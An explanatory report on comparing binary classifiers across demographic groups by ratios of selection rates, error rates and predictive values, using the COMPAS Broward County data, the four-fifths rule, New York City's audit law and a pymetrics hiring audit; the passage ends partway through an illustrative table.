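# Comparing classifiers across groups by ratio: selection rates, error rates and the random-classifier baseline

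## The rates of a classifier and the example used throughout

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A bank's model may sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and a court's risk tool may sort defendants into a higher-risk and a lower-risk class. When the cases are people, a common question is whether the rule affects two groups differently, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. The usual way to compare the groups is to divide the share of one group that gets a certain result by the share of the other group that gets it, and see how far the ratio is from 1. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring, works this way, and so does Aequitas, a software toolkit for checking classifiers for bias. According to *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, researchers in educational testing already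 knew similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.

The word "share" is ambiguous because a classifier with two classes has at least eight of them. For the same decisions, one share can be nearly equal for two groups while another differs by a factor of two. So before taking a ratio, one has to know which people are in each share's numerator and which are in its denominator.

### The four cells

Checking a classifier takes two facts about each person: the class that the classifier predicted and the class that turned out to be right, which has the name "actual label". By convention one of the two classes is the "positive" class and the other the "negative" class. Every person then falls into one of four cells:

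- True positives: the prediction was positive, and so is the actual label.
- False positives: the prediction was positive, but the actual label is negative.
- False negatives: the prediction was negative, but the actual label is positive.
- True negatives: the prediction was negative, and so is the actual label.

The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Every rate below is one cell or a sum of cells, divided by another sum of cells.

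*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an invented example of 60 loan applicants, the "orange group", with repayment as the positive class. Forty of them would repay and 20 would default. The model correctly classifies 28 of the repayers (true positives) and 12 of the defaulters (true negatives). It misclassifies the other 12 repayers as defaulters (false negatives) and the other 8 defaulters as repayers (false positives).

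Two rates have the size of the whole group as their denominator. The base rate is the share of the group whose actual label is positive, here 40/60, or 0.67, and it does not depend on the classifier. The selection rate is the share that the classifier predicts positive, here 36/60, or 0.60. Because the selection rate does not depend on the actual labels, an auditor can calculate it on the day of the decisions, before anyone knows which of them were mistakes.

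Other rates divide by the number of people with a given actual label. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier predicted positive (28 of 40, or 0.70). The false negative rate is the share of those same people it predicted negative (12 of 40, or 0.30), so the two rates always add up to 1. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier predicted positive (8 of 20, or 0.40), and the true negative rate is the share of them it predicted negative (12 of 20, or 0.60).

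Positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that are correct, 28 of 36, or 0.78. Negative predictive value is the share of negative predictions that are correct, 12 of 24, or 0.50.

In the notation of *Classification*, each of these is the probability of an event given a condition, and swapping the event and the condition gives the predictive values. The true positive rate, or "recall" to programmers, is the probability of a positive prediction given a positive label. Positive predictive value, or "precision", is the probability of a positive label given a positive prediction. People mix them up because they share a numerator. Garg and colleagues also have a "blue group", in which the model wrongly passes 4 of 20 defaulters. Their text gives the false positive rates of the orange and blue groups as 0.2 and 0.4, but their own counts give 0.4 and 0.2, so it is worth recomputing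 rates from the four counts.

### What "positive" means

"Positive" is a technical label for the class that somebody chose to code as 1, and it does not imply a benefit. Garg and colleagues use the word both for a student who passes a test and for a parolee who commits a new crime. A false positive in the loan example is a defaulter who gets the money, but in a courtroom it is usually a person whom the tool wrongly marks as dangerous. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and it can happen within a single publication. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, first explain a false positive as a low-risk person whom the algorithm mistakes for a future reoffender. Later, extra false positives stand for extra future criminals whom a court releases. Either usage is legitimate, but a reader who applies the first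 definition to the later results will read them backwards. The interpretation of a ratio of selection rates also depends on whether the predicted class helps or hurts the person.

### The Broward County scores

The standard example in this field is a set of COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, now named Equivant, developed it, and Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS became famous in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which described such software as biased against Black people.

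The Broward scores date from 2013 and 2014, and this report uses them only to illustrate the arithmetic. They cannot show how current tools treat people. Equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, a page about the product's history, describes many updates since the first version in 1996 and a full revision named COMPAS-R Core. According to Equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*, the revised tool has fewer items and adds up points in a way that users can follow.

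ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the counts come from. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Removing people with less than two years of follow-up information left 7,214. The sheriff's office had recorded 3,696 of them as Black and 2,454 as white. The two-group calculations leave out the other 1,064, who were Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "other".

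Using a ten-point score as a classifier requires a cut-off. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted medium and high scores as positive predictions because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Below, a "flagged" defendant is one with a medium or high score. A defendant's true label is positive if they are arrested again within two years.

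| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, new arrest) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives (flagged, no new arrest) | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives (not flagged, new arrest) | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives (not flagged, no new arrest) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Everybody | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The false positive rates depend heavily on the cut-off, which Bao, Zhou and colleagues call arbitrary in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). When ProPublica flagged only the "high" scores, the rates fell from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants.

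Dividing the counts gives the rates.

| Rate | Divides by | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everybody | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Selection rate (flagged) | everybody | 0.588 | 0.348 |
| True positive rate | people with a new arrest | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| False negative rate | people with a new arrest | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| False positive rate | people without a new arrest | 0.448 | 0.235 |
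| Positive predictive value | flagged people | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| Negative predictive value | people not flagged | 0.650 | 0.712 |

Anyone checking these rates against Aequitas's worked analysis of the same data could confuse two columns, because both are described as "Predicted Positive Ratio". The column "pprev" holds the selection rate, which is 0.588 for Black defendants. The column "ppr" holds 0.655, which is the Black share of all 3,317 flagged people and depends on how many Black people are in the data.

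Of the 805 + 990 = 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 805, a rate of 805/1,795 = 0.448. Of the 349 + 1,139 = 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, it flagged 349, a rate of 349/1,488 = 0.235. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 1.91, the figure behind ProPublica's statement that Black defendants who did not reoffend were "nearly twice as likely" to get a higher-risk score. White defendants are the comparison group here, meaning the group whose rate goes in the denominator. With Black defendants as the comparison group, the ratio is 0.52.

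The choice of denominator inside each rate matters even more. Dividing the same 805 people by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged gives the share of flags that turned out wrong, 37.0%. For white defendants the share is slightly worse, at 349 of 854, or 40.9%. Northpointe based its defence of the scores on rates of this sort, while ProPublica based its criticism on the false positive and false negative rates.

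Two formulas tie the rates together. Writing *p* for a group's base rate:

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

positive predictive value = *p* × true positive rate / selection rate

For Black defendants, the selection rate is 0.514 × 0.720 + 0.486 × 0.448 = 0.588, as in the table. The formulas for the selection rate and the predictive values both use the base rate, so an error in the base rate affects them even if the true and false positive rates are correct.

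### An arrest is not a crime

The positive label in these data is re-arrest. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing, but the label still records what the police did. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that there are reliable figures for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) lists the familiar reasons for distrusting arrest as a substitute for crime: many crimes go undetected, enforcement is heavier in some places than others, and some groups are arrested more often at the same level of offending. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) likewise attributes part of the COMPAS labels to differences in policing between areas.

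It is hard to say how much this distorts a comparison between Black and white defendants. For drug offences the gap looks large: Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up 29% of arrests and an estimated 12.5% of users. The picture is less clear for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested for assault and robbery, with large differences between places and types of offence. The error therefore probably does not always run in the same direction, so no single correction factor would correct the table.

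Because the label records arrests rather than crimes, a "false positive" may be someone who committed a crime but was never caught, and a "true positive" may be someone the police arrested without good cause. Bao and colleagues add that only people who are not detained can have a new arrest, so earlier detention decisions also shape the data. The selection rate is the only rate in the table that doesn't use the label.

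### A mistake in the counts

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found a clear error in the counts by sorting the defendants by COMPAS screening date. ProPublica's court records ran to 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. The reporters dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. As a result, 998 of the 3,251 people with a positive label should not have been in the data.

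Removing the 998 re-arrested defendants lowers the base rate to 0.43 for Black defendants and 0.30 for white defendants. Positive predictive value drops to 0.55 and 0.49, and negative predictive value rises to 0.73 and 0.78. The false positive rates do not change, because they include only people without a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change (0.279 and 0.488), because COMPAS had flagged the 998 about as often as the other re-arrested defendants. Barenstein's figures also imply selection rates of about 0.57 and 0.32, a little below the published 0.588 and 0.348.

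The uncorrected counts are fine for practising the calculations, and Barenstein observed that most researchers had used them without looking closely. Anyone drawing conclusions about Broward County should start from the corrected counts, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did for their error counts.

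## The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

If group A has selection rate *s*(A) and group B has *s*(B), then

selection-rate ratio = *s*(A) / *s*(B)

and group B is the comparison group. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reprint a small example that US agencies published in 1979. An employer receives applications from 80 white and 40 Black people and hires 48 and 12 of them. The selection rates are 48/80 = 0.60 and 12/40 = 0.30, and dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 0.50. Equal rates would give 1. (Dividing the rejection rates, 0.70 and 0.40, gives 1.75, which is a separate comparison and not the first one upside down.)

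### Versions of the ratio

The names "disparate impact ratio", "impact ratio" and "adverse impact ratio" cover three calculations that can disagree:

- Disadvantaged group over advantaged group. The analyst decides beforehand which group is which. The result can be any number from 0 upwards, and a value above 1 means that the supposedly disadvantaged group had the higher rate.
- Each group over the group with the highest rate. This gives one ratio per group, and none of them exceeds 1.
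- The smaller of the two quotients, *s*(A)/*s*(B) or *s*(B)/*s*(A). With more than two groups, this becomes the lowest rate over the highest. The result is a single number between 0 and 1.

In the Broward County data, COMPAS flagged 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants. The ratio of these rates is 1.69 with white defendants as the comparison group and 0.59 with Black defendants. A reader who sees only the smaller ratio, 0.59, cannot tell which group COMPAS flagged more often.

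With three groups, the choice of reference group can change whether selection rates pass the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority group, 65% of a small second group and 45% of a third. The third group's ratio is 45/50 = 0.90 relative to the majority, which passes, but 45/65 = 0.69 relative to the group with the highest rate, which fails. Watkins and Chen raise this problem against definitions that always put the majority in the denominator, since the largest group may not have the highest selection rate.

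Some tools express the smaller-quotient test as a band, in which a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. The upper limit is 1/0.8. (Watkins and Chen print it as 1/(1 − 0.8), which would be 5, but this is a slip.)

### What the software returns

AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, divides the selection rate of the "unprivileged" group by that of the "privileged" group, which the user specifies. If the user supplies actual labels but no predictions, the same function returns the ratio of base rates. For the Broward data, that would be 1.31 instead of 1.69.

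*Common fairness metrics*, a guide for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the "demographic parity ratio" as the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest. Its example has 18 people in three groups with selection rates of 3/4, 3/6 and 4/8, so the ratio is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes the ratio as AIF360 does, dividing the selection rate of "facet d" by that of "facet a". AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* gives the example of a model that grants loans to 60% of middle-aged applicants and 50% of everybody else, and writes the ratio as .5/.6 = 0.8. The correct figure is 0.83, so the rounding makes the example appear to be exactly at the four-fifths threshold when it is above it. The page nevertheless calls the result an adverse impact. The rule would not cover this case anyway, because it concerns employment and the guidelines that contain it exclude age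 discrimination.

The ratio is undefined when the classifier selects nobody in the comparison group. By default, AIF360 then returns 0 and raises a warning, and users can set the returned value to 0 or 1. The unprivileged group did at least as well as the privileged group in this case, although a 0 looks like the worst possible result for it. If the classifier selected nobody in either group, the rates are equal and 1 is the sensible value. If it selected some of the unprivileged group, neither 0 nor 1 describes the situation. The Fairlearn and Amazon pages do not define a value for an undefined ratio. Under Fairlearn's version, the ratio can be undefined only when the classifier selects nobody at all.

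### Where the 80% comes from

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to guidance that California issued in 1972, but find no official reason for the number. They quote an account in which the drafters wanted a statistical test, but the state's consultants had no practical way to run one, so the drafters chose 80% as a compromise between camps that favoured 70% and 90%. A federal contracting office adopted the figure in a 1974 memo. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, then wrote it into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The EEOC was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to sort them.

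Under the four-fifths rule in title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In an example from the agencies' 1979 guidance, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate, which is the highest, gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact, since the Hispanic rate is exactly four-fifths of the white rate and the Black rate is above it.

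The Guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. According to the 1979 guidance, the rule is "not intended as a legal definition" but keeps the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies.

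Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies demanded a validity study, meaning evidence that a test measures what the job requires, only where they found adverse impact. These studies were expensive, so employers had a strong motive to keep their selection-rate ratios above 0.8.

A disparate-impact case doesn't require proof that the employer intended to discriminate, and it has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. The ratio can help only with the first step, where most courts prefer tests of statistical significance. In 1988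 the Supreme Court described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

### The outcome as a clue to group membership

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a mathematical definition. They code the minority group as *X* = 0, the majority as *X* = 1 and a successful outcome as *C* = YES. A data set has disparate impact if

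Pr(*C* = YES | *X* = 0) / Pr(*C* = YES | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8

Under this definition, the Hispanic applicants in the 1979 example, whose ratio is exactly 0.8, count as adversely affected, though they do not under the Guidelines. A later definition in the same paper uses a strict inequality, which matches the Guidelines.

Feldman and colleagues relate the selection-rate ratio to the positive likelihood ratio used in medical testing, which is the probability of a positive result for people with a disease divided by the probability of a positive result for people without it. If we treat being hired as the positive result and belonging to the majority as the disease, the likelihood ratio is the majority's selection rate divided by the minority's, which is the reciprocal of the selection-rate ratio.

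By Bayes' theorem, the odds of group membership given a result are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Among the 120 applicants of the first example, the odds that a random applicant is white are 80 to 40, or 2. The likelihood ratio for being hired is the ratio of selection rates, 0.60/0.30 = 2. The odds that a hired person is white are therefore 4, which matches the counts of 48 to 12. If the ratio were 1, the odds would stay at 2, and knowing that someone was hired would not help to guess their race. Knowing that someone was rejected would not help either, because equal selection rates imply equal rejection rates. This holds for the outcome taken alone, and other facts about a person may still reveal their race. Equal selection rates also don't ensure that the right people are chosen in either group.

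The paper's main theorem concerns how well one can guess a person's group from those other facts. The paper measures this by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of the minority mistaken for majority members and the share of the majority mistaken for minority members. A coin flip has a balanced error rate of 1/2. According to the theorem, a data set "admits disparate impact" if and only if it allows guesses with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority that is selected.

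To prove one direction, suppose that a classifier selects a share β of the minority and a share *m* of the majority. A guesser that labels everybody selected "majority" and everybody else "minority" is wrong about a share β of the minority and a share 1 − *m* of the majority, so its balanced error rate is (1 + β − *m*)/2. If the selection-rate ratio is 0.8 or less, *m* is at least 1.25β, and the error is at most (1 − 0.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8. Rates of 0.48 and 0.60 give (0.48 + 0.40)/2 = 0.44, which is exactly 1/2 − 0.48/8. For the other direction, suppose that a guesser meets this bound. By the same algebra, a classifier that selects everybody the guesser labels "majority" has a ratio of at most 0.8.

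So the theorem is correct for each classifier if β is that classifier's own selection rate for the minority. As worded, though, it is about a data set, which has no single β, and read that way it can fail. Suppose that 1% of the minority and 2% of the majority went to a certain school, and nothing else in the data differs between the groups. An employer that hired everyone from this school and no one else would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, so the data admit disparate impact. The best possible guesser of group membership has a balanced error rate of (0.01 + 0.98)/2 = 0.495. If β were the employer's present selection rate for the minority, say 0.5, the theorem would imply an error of at most 0.4375, which no guesser can achieve. With the school rule's own β of 0.01, the bound is 0.49875, and the guesser meets it.

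Feldman and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to certify that an employer's decisions have no disparate impact without access to the employer's algorithm. If nobody can guess the group from the attributes that an employer uses, then no decision rule built on those attributes can have disparate impact. In practice an auditor can only try some prediction program, and its failure does not prove that a better one would fail too. Certification is also hard for very selective employers, because the bound approaches 1/2 as β shrinks, so disparate impact can be possible even when the group can be guessed only slightly better than by chance.

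### From rule of thumb to metric

Watkins and Chen object to this whole line of work, as they had in a 2022 report with Michael McKenna. They point out that in law, "disparate impact" refers to a body of legislation and cases, to a court's finding and to the reasoning behind that finding. The four-fifths rule is an optional part of the first step in that reasoning. They then list how the wording changed between the Guidelines and Feldman's definition. A ratio that certain agencies generally regard as evidence became the definition of disparate impact, employment decisions became decisions of any kind, several racial and ethnic groups became two, and the group with the highest rate became the majority.

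Watkins and Chen also argue that software spread the simplified version of the four-fifths rule. Of the seven fairness tools they surveyed, all but Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring company pymetrics, described the ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Aequitas applied the band from 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates as well. They conclude that people who compute the ratio under a legal name will think they have done a legal analysis, and that firms may pass off a good score as compliance. They ask computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact".

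The legal premises are solid, and the arithmetic with three groups shows that replacing the group with the highest selection rate with the majority group is a real change. The claim about harm has less support. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits affect people, and that it is hard to show that Feldman's paper caused the spread. Feldman and colleagues had written that disparate impact is not illegal in itself and that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula. The objection applies to the name and the threshold. Fairlearn computes the same quantity under another name, with a warning that the 80% rule has no validity outside US employment law.

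Raghavan and Kim accept the ratio's place in the law but argue that it flags some small disparities and misses some larger ones. If an employer hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, although only one in 200 Black applicants misses out on a job they would have had at the white rate. An employer that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although 17 in every 100 Black applicants miss out in this way. The ratio is also unstable in small samples, where a single hire can push it across the threshold. It does not measure accuracy either. A model that selects people at random, with the same probability in each group, passes easily.

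Their other argument concerns developers who build the threshold into a model by searching for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths. Whether a model passes depends on the people in the data, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. The developer chooses the data before deployment and has a reason to choose data on which the model passes, because passing lowers the legal risk. For instance, the developer could add well-qualified members of the group with the lower selection rate, which raises the measured ratio but does not help real applicants. Similarly, an employer with a scoring model can look for the one cut-off at which the selection rates match, even if the ranking as a whole favours one group.

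Yet Raghavan and Kim want to keep comparisons of selection rates as a starting point, for reasons that apply to the ratio too. An employer never learns how the people it turned away would have performed, so it can calculate selection rates for real applicants but not error rates. Biased labels also cannot distort selection rates. If a company trains a model on its own discriminatory hiring decisions, the model may have acceptable error rates against those labels, but the gap in selection rates will remain. Finally, several models often have about the same accuracy but very different gaps, and a legal test on selection rates gives firms a reason to look for the models with smaller gaps. For audits before deployment, Raghavan and Kim would add accuracy overall and by group, and a check that the same score means the same thing in each group. They would not let a passed audit protect a firm from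 later lawsuits.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires some employers to have this ratio calculated. According to *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, a post by Holistic AI, which sells audit software, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have needed an independent audit since July 2023. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for at least sex and race or ethnicity. The law sets no threshold, though many people in the industry use the four-fifths rule's 0.8.

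Many hiring tools produce scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The city first proposed comparing average scores, but Holistic AI showed that one extreme score could lift a group's ratio above 0.8. The revised proposal compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can also mislead. If all the men score about 50, while half the women score about 25 and half about 75, the ratio is near 1, but an employer that interviews the top 20% will interview almost no men.

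The law has had limited effect so far, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite research that calls this "null compliance" and point out that the city's guidance seems to let a vendor merge data from several employers into one audit. Merging can hide disparities in individual jobs. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool recommends 60 men and 30 women for one, and 30 men and 60 women for the other. Each job has a ratio of 0.5, but in the merged data the tool recommends 90 of 200 applicants of each sex, so the ratio is 1.

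### An audit of 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues measured how much merging hides in practice, using pymetrics data on 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. An applicant who scores above 0.5 gets a "recommend", and employers usually reject the rest without further review.

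The researchers first calculated the ratio for all applications combined, as pymetrics had done in its own published analysis, and then for each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

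| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 0.5% |

In the merged data, every group's selection-rate ratio is well above 0.8. Yet 25.87% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 14.74% of applications from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants. If each group had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group for those positions, 11,513 more Black and 29,320 more Asian applications would have received a recommendation.

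These results also bear on Raghavan and Kim's warning about developers who optimise for the ratio. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint against adverse impact. Some models still failed with real applicants. A mismatch between the development data and the real applicants would explain this, but the study's researchers could not confirm it because they did not see how pymetrics developed the models.

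The study has other limits. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the count of affected positions is probably too low. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who was suited to a job, so they cannot tell whether the gaps were justified. They do not claim that any employer broke the law. The data come from one vendor with an unusual method, and résumé-screening tools may behave differently.

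### Legal standing at the end of 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory that gave rise to the ratio. Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", targeted it in April 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The office argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects alone and push them towards decisions based on race. Under its opinion, aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

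The first charge is right that the ratio takes no account of intent, but it leaves out the employer's chance to justify a test. The second charge resembles Raghavan and Kim's point that a numerical threshold changes how firms behave. They want additional tests for that reason, while the Justice Department wants to narrow the liability itself.

According to *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, deleted its references to the Guidelines effective 31 July 2026, but agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective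 date in January 2027. No final rule had been reported by early December. The law firm Ogletree notes that the EEOC's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law.

Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the 0.8 threshold from the EEOC's own enforcement, though other agencies could keep using it. Disparate impact would remain in the Civil Rights Act because Congress wrote it into the text. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, stresses this point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* and argues that the Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers whom an AI system screens out unfairly. Private plaintiffs can still sue under those provisions, using the significance tests that courts already preferred to the four-fifths rule. New York's audit requirement is city law and does not depend on the Guidelines.

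## Ratios of error rates and predictive values

The selection-rate ratio treats correct and mistaken predictions alike. To compare how often a classifier is wrong about two groups, analysts divide the other rates in the same way. Each of these ratios covers only some members of each group, so it answers a question about those people alone. For the Broward County data, with white defendants as the comparison group, the ratios are:

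| Ratio of | People it covers | Question | Black over white |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | people with a new arrest | How many times as often did COMPAS flag them? | 1.38 |
| False negative rates | people with a new arrest | How many times as often did COMPAS miss them? | 0.59 |
| False positive rates | people without a new arrest | How many times as often did COMPAS flag them wrongly? | 1.91 |
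| Positive predictive values | flagged people | How many times as often was the flag correct? | 1.06 |
| Negative predictive values | people not flagged | How many times as often was the low score correct? | 0.91 |

The error rates differ a lot between the groups but the predictive values differ little, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both cite accurate numbers. The predictive value is the relevant figure for a judge deciding how far to trust a flag, because the judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The false positive rate describes people who do not reoffend, and nobody can identify them until two years have passed.

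A rate and its complement give different ratios for the same gap. Here the ratio is 1.38 for true positive rates but 0.59 for false negative rates. The ratio is 0.91 for negative predictive values, while Aequitas also reports a ratio of 1.21 for the share of low scores that turned out wrong (35.0% against 28.8%). When both groups have high success rates, the ratio of those rates stays close to 1 even if one group's failure rate is several times the other's.

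Garg and colleagues collect the standard names for equality of these rates across groups. "Equalized odds" requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, while "equality of opportunity" requires only equal true positive rates. "Predictive parity" usually means equal positive predictive values, though some writers also require equal negative predictive values.

The COMPAS pattern also appears in the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics*, which trains a model on invented hiring data. The model rejects 35.7% of the suitable non-binary applicants and 18.9% of the suitable men, a ratio of 1.89. But its positive predictive values for the two groups are 0.818 and 0.811, a ratio of 1.01.

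### The identity that links the ratios

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number of true positives is *pN* × true positive rate, and the number of false positives is (1 − *p*)*N* × false positive rate. Dividing true positives by false positives gives the odds that a flag is correct, which are also PPV/(1 − PPV), where PPV is the positive predictive value. Rearranging,

false positive rate = true positive rate × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV]

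Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relation to study scores that predict reoffending. Writing it once for each group and dividing gives an identity for the ratios:

false positive rate ratio = ratio of base-rate odds × inverse ratio of predictive-value odds × true positive rate ratio

In the Broward data, the odds of a new arrest were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants, or 1.059, and 966 to 1,488 for white defendants, or 0.649. The ratio of Black to white odds is 1.63. The odds that a flag was correct were 1,369 to 805 for Black defendants, or 1.70, and 505 to 349 for white defendants, or 1.45. Here the ratio of white to Black odds is 1.45/1.70 = 0.85. Multiplying these two ratios by the true positive rate ratio of 1.38 gives 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38 = 1.91, the false positive rate ratio in the table.

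Among Black defendants, the base rate was higher and COMPAS flagged a higher share of the people who were re-arrested. Both differences widen the gap in false positive rates, while the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants narrows it a little.

With Barenstein's corrected counts, the ratio of positive predictive values rises to about 1.1, while the false positive rate ratio stays at 1.91.

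### Why the ratios cannot all equal 1

Suppose that the true positive rates, the false positive rates and the positive predictive values are each the same in both groups. Three of the four terms in the identity are then 1, so the ratio of base-rate odds must be 1 as well. If the base rates differ, at least one of the other ratios has to move away from 1. With the Broward base rates, a designer who equalised two of the rates would get one of these results:

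- Equal true positive rates and equal predictive values imply a false positive rate ratio of 1.63.
- Equal predictive values and equal false positive rates imply a true positive rate ratio of 1/1.63 = 0.61, so the tool would miss many more of the Black defendants who go on to a new arrest.
- Equal true and false positive rates imply that the odds of a correct flag are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If the white predictive value stayed at 0.59, the Black one would be 0.70.

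There is an exception when the classifier makes no false positives. Both false positive rates are then 0 and both positive predictive values are 1, whatever the base rates, and the identity does not apply because it would require dividing by zero. But if the classifier misses some people at the same rate in both groups, the negative predictive values differ, because the misses make up a larger share of the unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate. When base rates differ, only a classifier that makes no errors can have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups.

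The conflict grows with the difference in base rates. Base rates of 0.40 and 0.41 have an odds ratio of 1.04, so a classifier could keep every ratio within a few per cent of 1. The conflict matters in Broward County because the odds ratio there is 1.63.

The ratio of positive predictive values equals the true positive rate ratio times the base-rate ratio, divided by the selection-rate ratio. Garg and colleagues show that a classifier can therefore have equal selection rates and equal positive predictive values only if the true positive rate ratio is the reciprocal of the base-rate ratio, which for Broward County would be 0.394/0.514 = 0.77. They add that such a classifier is of limited use when base rates are far apart, because it has to perform badly for one group.

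### Professional and amateur thieves

An artificial example shows how far the ratios can diverge. Suppose that every convicted thief is either a professional or an amateur, and that 90% of professionals and 10% of amateurs reoffend. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and another has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The court can tell which thieves are professionals, and it flags all of them and nobody else.

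| | Mostly professional group | Mostly amateur group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffends | 90 | 9 |
| Flagged, does not reoffend | 10 | 1 |
| Not flagged, reoffends | 1 | 10 |
| Not flagged, does not reoffend | 9 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10/19 = 53% | 1/91 = 1% |
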